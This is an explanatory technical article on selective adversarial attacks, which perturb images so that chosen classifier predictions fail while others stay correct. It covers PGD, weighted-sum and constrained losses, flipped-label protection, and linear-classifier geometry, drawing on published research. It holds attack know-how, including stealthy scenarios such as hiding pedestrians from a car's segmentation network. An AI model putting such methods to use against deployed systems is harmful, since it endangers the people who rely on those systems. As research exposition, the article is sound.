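# Multi-objective adversarial attacks that degrade some predictions and preserve others

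## What does it mean to attack some predictions and protect others?

A selective attack is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes some chosen predictions wrong and keeps other chosen predictions right. It grew out of the ordinary adversarial attack, which aims only to cause wrong predictions. Researchers have studied ordinary attacks since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The two aims of a selective attack usually conflict, because a change that spoils one prediction tends to spoil others.

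### How an ordinary attack works

Take a classifier f, an image x and the image's true label y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that looks much like x to a person but gets a wrong label from f, where δ is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

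The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how bad a prediction is. It is near zero when the model gives the true label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value rises.

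With no limit on δ, an attacker could swap the photo for a different one. The perturbation budget ε rules this out by requiring ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the L∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes one jump: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, takes many smaller steps. At each one it recomputes the gradient at the current image, moves a distance α along it and, if the result is over budget, goes back to the nearest image within the budget. In the L2 version a step is

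x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Proj( xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂ ), with gₜ = ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y),

where Proj is the return to the budget.

The attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, to compute the gradient exactly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to either estimate the gradient or attack a substitute model and hope that the same attack works on the target. Most work on selective attacks assumes white-box access, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

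### One attack, four face classifiers

In *Attack Some while Protecting Others* (ACM CCS 2023), Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues trained four separate networks on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photos. Each network predicts one binary label for the same photo: the person's gender, whether they wear glasses, whether they are 30 or older, or whether they count as "pretty". The researchers then ran a PGD L2 attack on the gender classifier alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), gives a budget of 4 and 200 steps.

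Gender accuracy fell from 93.76% to 3.73%, as intended. But accuracy on glasses also fell, from 98.69% to 88.42%, even though the glasses classifier shares no weights with the gender classifier and the attack did not use it. The age and "pretty" classifiers each lost more than 20 percentage points.

Now suppose the attacker wants the glasses classifier to keep working. The attacked set is the set of predictions the attacker wants to fail, which here contains gender. The protected set is the set of predictions the attacker wants to stay correct, which here contains glasses. Age and "pretty" are in neither set, so they are bystanders. Collateral accuracy is the post-attack accuracy on everything outside the attacked set, so it covers glasses, age and "pretty". In the plain PGD attack, the protected set was empty, so all three were bystanders.

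Spillover can be smaller than this. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, trained 40 separate networks on the same photo collection, one for each attribute, and found that most perturbations aimed at one attribute left the others alone. Among the exceptions, 26% of the images that fooled the "goatee" network also flipped the "no beard" network. A likely reason for the difference is that Rozsa and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would flip the chosen attribute, whereas Belavadi and colleagues chose the perturbation size limit that gave the strongest attack. In the same study by Rozsa and colleagues, spillover was larger when one network predicted all 40 attributes, with more than 70% of the successful "goatee" attacks also flipping "no beard".

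### The forms of the problem

In the face example, several separate models read the same input, and the attacker perturbs it while protecting the outputs of some of the models. The models can also all do the same task. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, made images that an "enemy" classifier gets wrong and a "friend" classifier gets right, with 100% success on both counts for two datasets of small images. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, took five handwritten-digit classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights and found it easy to fool some without fooling the others.

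Other selective attacks deal with tasks that share a network. A multi-task network has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of features, and a small "head" for each task, which turns those features into an answer. The attacker again perturbs the image, but every head receives the same altered features, and the protected heads must still get the right answer from them. *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks one task in networks that segment a scene into objects and also estimate depth, and requires that the loss on each protected task not exceed its value on the clean image.

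Zhe and colleagues study a harder case, in which the attacker has the backbone but neither the head nor any labelled data for the task under attack (the hidden task). The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the network on the other, visible tasks until the copy has forgotten the hidden one. The attacker then searches for an image perturbation that makes the original backbone produce the same features as the fine-tuned copy does for the clean image. Those features still work for the visible tasks but are of little use for the hidden one.

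An attack on a single classifier can target some classes and protect the others. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compute one universal perturbation, a fixed pattern added to every image, designed to make the classifier fail on images from some classes and still recognise images from the rest. The attacked and protected predictions concern different images, which share only the perturbation. The attacker does not need to know an image's class before adding the pattern. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), the same group later made a version that pushes images of one class towards a particular wrong class.

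Finally, a multi-label model assigns many labels to one image, and an attacker can perturb the image to change some labels and protect others. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) divides the labels into those to flip, those to hold fixed and those that don't matter to the attacker. In one test, the model has 20 object labels, and the attack has to remove the label "person" from a photo without changing the other 19.

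### Why anyone would want this

A common reason to protect some predictions is stealth. Zhang and colleagues argue that whoever runs the system will easily notice a fault that affects every class, but is less likely to be suspicious if only a few classes fail. Guo and colleagues warn that if a car's network stops segmenting pedestrians properly but still estimates depth well, the result could be catastrophic, with no general failure for anyone to notice.

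An attacker may also need the outputs to agree with each other, or with what people already know. Belavadi and colleagues imagine someone who alters photos of high-school students to pass a job eligibility test. If an age classifier then puts the whole group at 30, the mismatch is likely to expose the attack. Song and colleagues describe an image spammer who wants a filter to pass a picture as harmless and a recommender system to keep labelling it as scenery, so that it reaches people who like scenery.

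The same methods can protect the privacy of the person in the photo. *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (Chhabra, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving-licence database, where a photo should confirm who someone is but be useless for any other analysis of the face. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017) presents a network trained to redraw face photos so that gender classifiers fail on them but face matchers still work. Zhe and colleagues describe an entrance camera that openly identifies visitors and secretly estimates their age and gender. A visitor would want the identification to work but the age and gender estimates to fail.

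These scenarios are all hypothetical examples from researchers. The privacy scenarios also fit poorly with white-box access, because a visitor at a door seldom has the weights of the classifier that processes the camera's images. Mirjalili and colleagues get around this by training against stand-in models and testing on different ones. Zhe and colleagues rely on the common practice among developers of building on public pre-trained backbones, often without changing them.

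### Where the idea came from

Several groups developed selective attacks for different problems. The friend-and-enemy set-up goes back to *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* (2017), a conference paper that preceded the journal article by Kwon and colleagues. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) lists a face-recognition version from 2019. Also in 2019, Song and colleagues formulated the multi-label attack, which specifies a set of labels to hold fixed. In 2020, Khan and colleagues presented an attack that selectively fools several networks, and Zhang and colleagues presented a class-selective universal perturbation. Belavadi and colleagues extended the idea to cover separate models that learn different concepts, in a 2021 preprint that became their 2023 CCS paper. Zhe and colleagues followed with a multi-task attack in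 May 2024, as did Guo and colleagues in November.

In the CCS paper, Belavadi and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to consider attacking and protecting multiple classifiers trained for different learning tasks. As worded, that claim is too broad, because Mirjalili and colleagues had already combined a gender classifier that should fail with a separate face matcher that should succeed. Mirjalili and colleagues also claimed to be the first to use adversarial training to build an image generator that helps one classifier and hinders another.

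Chhabra and colleagues came closer still in 2018. They defined a set of attributes to suppress, a set to preserve and a "do not care" condition for others. These correspond exactly to an attacked set, a protected set and bystanders. With white-box access and CelebA photos, they suppressed gender, "smiling" and "attractive" while preserving "heavy makeup" and "high cheekbones". In another experiment they suppressed gender while preserving the person's identity for a separate face-recognition network. Belavadi and colleagues discuss neither paper in their account of related work. They can fairly claim a narrower contribution. They used a fixed budget, where Chhabra and colleagues only penalised distortion, and they tested many different splits of the same classifiers into attacked and protected sets.

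### Comparing attacks that have two aims

Attacks with one aim can be ranked by their loss, with higher being better, but when there are two aims, one attack can be better than another on the first and worse on the second. The attacked loss is the prediction error on the attacked set, and the protected loss is the prediction error on the protected set. Both aims can be written as quantities to minimise, which are the protected loss and the negative of the attacked loss. Here are four imaginary perturbations of one photo, all within the same budget, meant to fool the gender classifier without degrading the glasses classifier's prediction.

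| Attack | Negative attacked loss (gender) | Protected loss (glasses) | Status among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 1.2 | Pareto optimal |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.5 | Pareto optimal |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.7 | dominated by attack 2 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.1 | Pareto optimal |

Attack 2 beats attack 3 in both columns, so it dominates attack 3, and nobody with these two aims has a reason to choose attack 3. A solution is Pareto optimal when no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Attacks 1, 2 and 4 are Pareto optimal. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that the Pareto optimal solutions reach, here (−3.0, 1.2), (−2.2, 0.5) and (−0.9, 0.1). For a real photo, the candidates are all the perturbations within the budget, so the front normally has far more than three points. A larger budget adds candidates and removes none, so it can only improve the front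 or leave it unchanged.

The definition does not rank attack 1 above attack 4. The choice depends on how much damage to the glasses prediction the attacker will accept for a surer error on gender. In the face experiment, too, neither attack dominates the other. When Belavadi and colleagues attacked gender and protected glasses, accuracy on glasses was 99.60%, compared with 88.42% under plain PGD, but accuracy on gender was 15.31%, compared with 3.73%.

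That last comparison uses accuracies, while the table uses losses, and a higher loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Once the gender classifier mislabels a photo, raising its loss further makes it more confident in the wrong label but doesn't add another error. Attack 1 might therefore reduce gender accuracy no more than attack 2 does, and still do more harm to the glasses prediction.

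## How are the attacked and protected losses written and combined?

The attacker's two aims are conditions on predictions, and Belavadi and colleagues begin by writing them that way. The attacker looks for the cheapest perturbation that makes every attacked classifier wrong and keeps every protected classifier right:

minimise H(δ) subject to fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ yᵢ for every attacked classifier i, and fⱼ(x + δ) = yⱼ for every protected classifier j.

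Here H is the cost of the perturbation, usually its norm, and yᵢ is the true label for classifier i.

For linear classifiers, a standard solver can find the exact answer. A linear binary classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. If y is the true label, again +1 or −1, the classifier is wrong when y(w·(x + δ) + b) ≤ 0 and right when that quantity is above zero. Each condition is a linear inequality in δ, so with an L1 or L∞ cost the whole problem becomes a linear program. (Solvers cannot enforce "above zero" strictly, so in practice the protected scores need a small positive margin.)

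Deep networks don't allow this because their predictions depend on δ in a highly non-linear way, and a condition such as fᵢ ≠ yᵢ is either true or false, so it has no gradient to follow. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) dealt with the same difficulty in ordinary attacks by replacing the condition with a smoother function that is zero or below exactly when the attack succeeds. They multiplied this function by a constant and added it to the size of the perturbation.

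### From two objectives to one

Selective attacks on deep networks also replace conditions with losses, but they usually fix the perturbation budget ε in advance. Writing L_att for the attacked loss and L_prot for the protected loss, the problem becomes

minimise ( −L_att(δ), L_prot(δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This has many Pareto optimal answers, and PGD needs a single number to improve. The weighted sum supplies one:

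minimise −L_att(δ) + w · L_prot(δ), with w > 0.

The weight w is the most attacked loss the attacker will give up to save one unit of protected loss. At w = 2, the attacker will give up at most two units. Among the imaginary attacks in the earlier table, attack 1 (−3.0, 1.2) has the lowest sum when w is below about 1.14, attack 2 (−2.2, 0.5) when w is between about 1.14 and 3.25, and attack 4 (−0.9, 0.1) when w is above 3.25.

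Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, used a sum of this kind to hide pedestrians from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They gave weight ω to the pixels the network had labeled as pedestrian and 1 − ω to all the others, which were supposed to keep their labels.

An attacker with a firm limit in mind may find an exchange rate awkward. Guo and colleagues instead raise the attacked loss as far as they can without pushing any protected loss above its clean value. Optimisation researchers know this as the epsilon-constraint method (its epsilon is the limit on the other objectives and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget). With u as the limit, it reads

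minimise −L_att(δ) subject to L_prot(δ) ≤ u and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Any Pareto optimal attack solves this problem when u equals the attack's own protected loss. Conversely, a solution to the problem is at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate beats it on every objective at once, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). If the solution is unique, it is Pareto optimal (*Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment*, 2025).

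In non-convex problems, which include attacks on deep networks, however, some Pareto optimal solutions do not minimise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. Suppose a fifth attack scores (−1.4, 0.35). None of the other four attacks dominates it. But it has a lower weighted sum than attack 2 only if w is above 5.33, and a lower one than attack 4 only if w is below 2, so no weight selects it. A limit of u = 0.4 does select it, because attacks 1, 2 and 3 break the limit and attack 4 does less damage.

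This matters for the method of Guo and colleagues, who state the problem with limits but solve it as a weighted sum because they judge the constrained version too difficult to solve directly. They raise the weight of any protected task that breaks its limit, either by hand between runs or automatically during the attack. They write that adjusting the weights is guaranteed to give a perturbation that meets the limits, but this guarantee is weak because leaving the image unchanged also meets them. The weights could still miss the strongest attack within the limits, as the example of the fifth attack shows. A limit on a segmentation loss also doesn't protect every pixel, because the loss is an average over pixels and some can get worse if others improve enough.

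### The flipped-label loss

Belavadi and colleagues use a weighted sum too, but with an unusual protected term. For M attacked and N protected classifiers, they

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), yᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ L(fⱼ(x + δ), flip(yⱼ)).

The first term is the attacked loss, averaged over the attacked classifiers. The second is the average loss of the protected classifiers, computed with a wrong label in place of the true one. Raising a classifier's loss on the wrong label moves it away from that label and so, with two classes, towards the true one. In the 2021 preprint, where every classifier is binary, Belavadi and colleagues write the flipped label as 1 − y. The two averages have equal preset weights, so a set's total weight doesn't depend on how many classifiers it has, and each classifier in a larger set gets a smaller share.

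Minimising the ordinary protected loss, with the true label, would also push a protected classifier towards the right answer, but the two versions differ in how hard they push and when. Let p be the probability that a binary classifier gives to the true label. The ordinary protected loss is −log p, and the flipped-label loss is −log(1 − p). Networks compute p from logits, which are raw scores, one for each class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the gradient of this kind of loss, called cross-entropy. The derivative with respect to the logit of the label used in the loss is that label's probability minus 1. The derivative with respect to any other label's logit is that other label's probability.

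Minimising the true-label loss and maximising the flipped-label loss both push the true label's logit up, but with different strengths. The true-label loss has derivative p − 1 with respect to that logit, so minimising it pushes with strength 1 − p. The flipped-label loss has derivative p, so maximising it pushes with strength p.

| Probability of the true label (p) | Push from the true-label loss (1 − p) | Push from the flipped-label loss (p) |
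|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The true-label loss has a large gradient when a protected prediction gives the true label a low probability p, and a small gradient when p is high. The flipped-label loss does the reverse. At p = 0.99, where the prediction needs no correction, its gradient is 99 times as large as that of the true-label loss. At p = 0.01, where the prediction is badly wrong, its gradient is almost zero.

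The attacked term maximises the true-label loss, so it pushes the attacked classifier's true logit down with strength 1 − p. Most attacks start from images that the classifiers label correctly and confidently. If both classifiers start at p = 0.99, the attacked term has a push of 0.01 and the protected term a push of 0.99, even with equal weights. The effect on the pixels also depends on how sensitive each logit is to the image, so the actual ratio will not be exactly 1 to 99. But PGD rescales every step to a fixed length, and unless the attacked logit is far more sensitive, most of the first few steps goes toward making the protected classifier more confident in a prediction that was already safe. The balance improves only as the attacked classifier loses confidence.

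Carlini and Wagner measured a similar imbalance in ordinary attacks. The average gradient of the cross-entropy was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. They concluded that no constant weight between the loss and the size of the perturbation could work throughout the search. The same reasoning applies to a constant weight between the attacked and protected losses.

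### Does the flipped label cause over-protection?

Over-protection is a rise in protected accuracy above its level before the attack. When Belavadi and colleagues attacked the glasses classifier and protected gender under an L2 budget, gender accuracy rose from 93.76% to 99.09%. They attribute such rises to the flipped labels, but the gradients suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Accuracy can rise only if some predictions that were wrong on the clean image become right. A wrong binary prediction has p below 0.5, where the true-label loss has a larger gradient than the flipped-label loss. Guo and colleagues, who use true-label losses for protection, also see over-protection. In one of their attacks on depth estimation, the protected segmentation score rose from 46.56 to 52.83. A likelier cause is that both groups push protected predictions towards the true label, whatever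 the model predicted before the attack.

The flipped-label loss probably weakens the attack more, because it keeps using part of every step on predictions that are already safe. This is an inference from the gradients, as Belavadi and colleagues do not report a side-by-side test of the two protective losses. Their experiments with different weights do show that extra weight on protection can weaken the attack much more than it helps the protected predictions. On UTKFace, another collection of face photos, they attacked gender and protected age. When they changed the attacked and protected weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, accuracy on age rose from 93.4% to 96.3%, but accuracy on gender rose from 34.2% to 60.9%. Guo and colleagues also warn that protective weights that are too large improve the protected tasks beyond their original level and weaken the attack.

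### More than two classes

With three or more classes, "the flipped label" could be any wrong label. Belavadi and colleagues choose the label whose loss differs most, in absolute value, from the loss on the true label. When the classifier favours the true label, this is always the least likely class, which is an odd choice of label to guard against.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.50 to the true label, 0.49 to a rival and 0.01 to a third class, which the rule picks as the flipped label. Maximising the loss on the third class pushes its logit down, but it also pushes the true logit up with strength 0.50 and the rival's up with strength 0.49, so the true label's lead grows with a strength of only 0.01. If the rival is slightly ahead, the same term pushes the rival up more than the true label and makes the error worse. In the original example, choosing the rival as the flipped label would widen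 the true label's lead with strength 1.01.

The results on UTKFace fit this account. With a binary age classifier, a plain L2 attack on gender cut age accuracy from 97.2% to 82.7%, and protecting age raised it to 95%. With three age bands, the plain attack cut age accuracy from 93.4% to 83.5%, and protection raised it only to 87.1%. But three age bands may also be harder to protect for other reasons, such as people whose ages are close to a boundary between bands, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

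### Losses that push evenly or stop in time

One remedy is to use logits instead of probabilities. A prediction's margin is the true label's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The margin's gradient with respect to each of these two logits has size 1 at every level of confidence. Using the margin also avoids a numerical failure in which p gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to exactly zero. In tests with two small image classifiers, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports 100% success for Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack. Versions of the attack that used probabilities or the cross-entropy failed on images whose cross-entropy was zero.

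When an attacker sums the margins of several networks, the scale of each network's logits affects how much it counts. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but makes its contribution to the sum ten times larger. Croce and Hein's "difference of logits ratio" corrects for this by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In ordinary attacks on 43 models trained to resist them, average accuracy fell to 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin and 48.53% with the ratio (lower means a stronger attack). The ratio needs at least three classes, so it would not work for the binary face classifiers.

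Another problem appears late in an attack. Once an attacked prediction is wrong, the cross-entropy keeps pushing it with a strength close to 1, while attacked predictions that are still confidently right get almost no push. Segmentation researchers run into this often, because one perturbation has to fool thousands of pixels. Several of them have changed the loss:

- *SegPGD* (2022) splits it into one part for pixels that are still right and another for pixels that are already wrong, so that the attacker can weight them differently.
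- *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions, which limits the influence of any one pixel. It also tests a cross-entropy that leaves out misclassified pixels altogether.
- *TsallisPGD* (2026) uses a bounded variant of the cross-entropy and lets the attacker choose the confidence level at which the gradient peaks.

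All three were designed to change the prediction at every pixel, with none protected. These changes can help a selective attack more, because a perturbation that does nothing for the attack can still damage the protected set. For universal perturbations that attack some classes and protect others, Zhang and colleagues chose a bounded margin loss for the attacked classes because the alternatives tended to outweigh the protection loss.

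The most direct remedy is to switch a term off when it has done its job. Metzen and colleagues saw the need for this in 2017. They pointed out that making correct pixels more confident can work against fixing the wrong ones, and they set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave the desired label with a confidence above 0.75. Carlini and Wagner's loss stops at a chosen margin κ. An attacker could treat both sets this way, with mᵢ as the margin of prediction i:

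minimise Σ max(0, mᵢ + κ) over the attacked set + w · Σ max(0, κ − mⱼ) over the protected set.

For a positive κ, this sum is zero exactly when every attacked prediction is wrong by at least κ and every protected prediction is right by at least κ. These are the conditions of the original constrained problem, with a safety margin. The weight w still affects the path PGD takes, but it affects which perturbations count as solutions only when nothing within the budget satisfies all the conditions. If κ is too small, rounding the pixels to whole values could undo the result, and if it is too large, the terms remain positive for longer than they need to.

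Switching off a loss term also helps enforce a limit u on the protected loss. Replacing w · L_prot with w · max(0, L_prot − u) makes the imaginary fifth attack the best of the five when u = 0.4 and w is above 8, although no ordinary weighted sum could select it.

### True labels or clean predictions

All of these losses need a label to measure against, either the true label or the clean prediction, which is the model's output on the unaltered image. Belavadi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use true labels. Metzen and colleagues use clean predictions because, they argue, a realistic attacker doesn't know the true labels. In their attack, pixels outside the pedestrians keep their predicted labels, and each pedestrian pixel takes the label of the nearest pixel outside. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) also protects predicted labels, using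 a mask that marks which pixels to fool and which to preserve.

An attacker with white-box access can get clean predictions by running the model once on the original image. True labels can be easy or nearly impossible to get. People who alter their own photos know their age and gender, but someone attacking a car's camera is unlikely to have the correct depth of every pixel in the scene.

The two choices also define success differently when the model's clean prediction was wrong. If an attack reversed every clean prediction of Belavadi and colleagues' gender classifier, accuracy would fall from 93.76% to 6.24%, because the original mistakes would become correct. To reach 0%, the attacker would have to know which predictions were mistakes and leave them unchanged.

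If an attack preserved every clean prediction of the protected gender classifier, accuracy would stay at 93.76%. The rise to 99.09% means that the attack changed the gender prediction for at least 53 of the 993 test photos. That would suit an attacker who wants correct predictions, but it might not suit one who wants to avoid notice, since anyone who compared the outputs with earlier ones could see the changes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict during training by using only images that the model already classifies correctly, so the true label and the clean prediction are the same.

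## When is a selective attack possible, and what does protection cost?

For linear classifiers, an attacker can calculate exactly whether a selective attack exists and how large the smallest one is. Let s = y(w·x + b) be a classifier's signed score, which is positive when the prediction is right. The label-signed weight vector u = yw points in the direction in which the signed score rises fastest. A perturbation δ changes the signed score of classifier i from sᵢ to sᵢ + uᵢ·δ, so a selective attack has to satisfy

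sᵢ + uᵢ·δ ≤ 0 for every attacked classifier i, and sⱼ + uⱼ·δ ≥ m for every protected classifier j.

Here m is the small positive margin used in place of "above zero". In practice the attacked scores also need a small margin, because a score of exactly zero is a tie.

### Finding the smallest attack

What remains is to minimise the size of δ under these conditions, and the form of the problem depends on the norm:

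- **L1:** minimise Σₖ tₖ, with −tₖ ≤ δₖ ≤ tₖ for every pixel k.
- **L∞:** minimise t, with −t ≤ δₖ ≤ t for every pixel k.
- **L2:** minimise Σₖ δₖ².

The L1 and L∞ versions are linear programs. A linear program can't contain absolute values, so the extra variables t replace them, and minimising tₖ lowers it until it equals |δₖ|. The L2 version is a quadratic program because its objective is quadratic and its conditions are linear. In all three, Belavadi and colleagues let the attacker weight the change to each pixel differently.

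Belavadi and colleagues call their method "integer linear programming" in the 2021 preprint, but none of the variables has to be an integer, and the CCS paper drops the word "integer". The distinction matters because integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, while solvers quickly handle ordinary linear programs with thousands of variables.

For real images, the attacker should also require 0 ≤ xₖ + δₖ ≤ 1, so that every pixel stays between black and white. The programs of Belavadi and colleagues don't include these limits. Perdomo and Singer (2019) include them in a similar quadratic program in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*. They show that the images on which a set of linear classifiers gives a particular pattern of answers form a convex region, so finding the nearest image with that pattern is tractable.

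A selective attack is tractable because the attacker has already decided which classifiers should fail. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the attacker specifies only a total error and must work out which classifiers to fool, once the number of classifiers can grow with the number of pixels. Having more than two classes also adds work. A ten-class classifier can be wrong in nine ways, each with its own convex region, so attacking three such classifiers could require solving 9³ = 729 programs and keeping the smallest solution. Protected classifiers don't multiply the count, because each has only one right answer.

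### The price of protecting one classifier

Suppose one classifier is attacked and another is protected, and their label-signed weight vectors, u_a and u_p, meet at an angle θ. The L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary is d_a = s_a/‖u_a‖ for the attacked classifier and d_p = s_p/‖u_p‖ for the protected one.

Without protection, the smallest attack moves the image a distance d_a directly against u_a, which also moves it d_a cos θ towards the protected boundary.

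If the attacker wants to hold the protected score fixed, δ must be perpendicular to u_p. The best such direction is the part of −u_a that is perpendicular to u_p, and each unit of movement along it brings the image sin θ closer to the attacked boundary. The attack therefore needs a length of d_a/sin θ, which is 1/sin θ times the smallest L2 change needed without protection. This factor is 1.15 when cos θ is 0.5, 2.29 when it is 0.9 and 7.09 when it is 0.99.

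*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses the same geometry, but its "protected" classifier is the rule that defines the true label. An attack counts only if it makes the model misclassify an input without changing the input's true label. The paper also finds that the more the two weight vectors overlap, the stronger the attack has to be.

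Holding the protected score fixed is usually stricter than necessary, because the prediction stays right until the score reaches zero. Let r = d_p/d_a be the protected classifier's slack, as a fraction of the distance the attack has to cover. The straight attack uses up cos θ of that distance. If r is larger than cos θ, the protected prediction survives and protection is free. Otherwise the attacker has to cancel the excess, d_a(cos θ − r), by also moving sideways, at right angles to u_a. Each unit of sideways movement gains sin θ of protected distance, so by Pythagoras the smallest change grows by a factor of

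√( 1 + ((cos θ − r)/sin θ)² ).

With r = 0 this is 1/sin θ again.

| Cosine of θ | No slack (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 3.61 | 1.97 |

Slack helps a lot when the classifiers are similar. At a cosine of 0.99, having the protected boundary three quarters as far away as the attacked one reduces the required perturbation from about seven times the size of an unconstrained attack to about two times. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the related point that if a model is poorly aligned with the true labelling rule, an attack can fool the model without changing the true label, even when the model's boundary is farther away than the true one.

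Protection takes no extra effort anywhere in the top row of the table because the vectors have a negative cosine, so lowering the attacked score also raises the protected one. Since u includes the label, whether this happens depends on the image as well as on the classifiers. For example, linear classifiers for "wears glasses" and "30 or older" might have weight vectors with a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because older people in the training photos wore glasses more often. For a 50-year-old with glasses, the label-signed vectors have the same cosine, and hiding the glasses makes the person look younger, which pushes the age prediction toward the wrong answer. For a 20-year-old with glasses, the cosine is −0.5, and looking younger supports the correct age prediction. So when two labels usually go together, protection tends to take a lot of extra effort on typical images and none on the exceptions.

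### A two-pixel example

Suppose the attacked classifier has u_a = (0.8, 0.6) and a signed score of 0.3, and the protected classifier has u_p = (1, 0) and a signed score of 0.1. The vectors u_a and u_p have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8.

The straight L2 attack is δ = (−0.24, −0.18), with length 0.30. It takes the protected score to −0.14, so both predictions fail. Holding the protected score fixed means leaving pixel 1 alone and darkening pixel 2 by 0.5. The best selective attack uses the slack: it darkens pixel 1 by 0.1, which brings the protected score down to zero, and pixel 2 by 0.367, for a length of 0.38. (These figures leave out the small margin m.)

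| Norm | Smallest plain attack | Smallest selective attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.375 | 0.467 | 1.24 |
| L2 | 0.300 | 0.380 | 1.27 |
| L∞ | 0.214 | 0.367 | 1.71 |

Protection hampers the attack most under L∞ here. A plain L∞ attack changes both pixels by the full amount, while the selective attack can hardly change pixel 1 and has to get most of its effect from pixel 2.

The example also shows how the linear case relates to the weighted sums that attackers use on deep networks. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the standard dual of a quadratic program, a companion problem with one nonnegative multiplier λ for each condition. Belavadi and colleagues derive it for the selective attack. When every pixel has the same cost, the smallest L2 perturbation is

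δ = ½ ( Σⱼ λⱼuⱼ − Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ ),

with j running over the protected classifiers and i over the attacked ones. Each u is the gradient of a signed score, so the best attack is a weighted sum of gradients, but the right weights depend on the image. In the two-pixel case, the protected multiplier is 0.64 times the attacked one. It would be 0.8 times with no slack, and zero if the protected score started at 0.24 or above. An attacker who presets one ratio for every image will push too hard for protection on some and too little on others.

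### When no attack exists

A selective attack always exists if the weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) and nothing limits the size of δ or the range of the pixels. The attacker can choose any new score for each classifier and solve for a perturbation that produces those scores. If the matrix U has the vectors uᵢ as its rows and the vector c lists the desired score changes, then δ = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹c produces exactly those changes with the smallest possible L2 norm. The weight vectors are normally independent because an image has many more pixels than there are classifiers.

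Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, adapted this idea to deep networks. They replaced each network with a linear approximation around the current image, took a step, and repeated. They tested three ways of choosing the step, one of which used a pseudo-inverse formula to aim for the point where all the decision boundaries meet. They warn that this point may be very far away or not exist, and in their tests on three small networks this version gave the largest perturbations. Like holding a protected score fixed, it requires exact values where inequalities would be enough.

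A budget can rule out a selective attack. In the two-pixel example, fooling the attacked classifier takes an L2 change of 0.30, and doing so while protecting the other takes 0.38, so a budget of 0.35 allows the first attack but not the second. The pixel range can also rule out a selective attack. If pixel 2 starts at 0.3, it can darken by at most 0.3, and pixel 1 can darken by at most 0.1 without changing the protected prediction. Together these changes lower the attacked score by at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26, which is less than the required 0.3.

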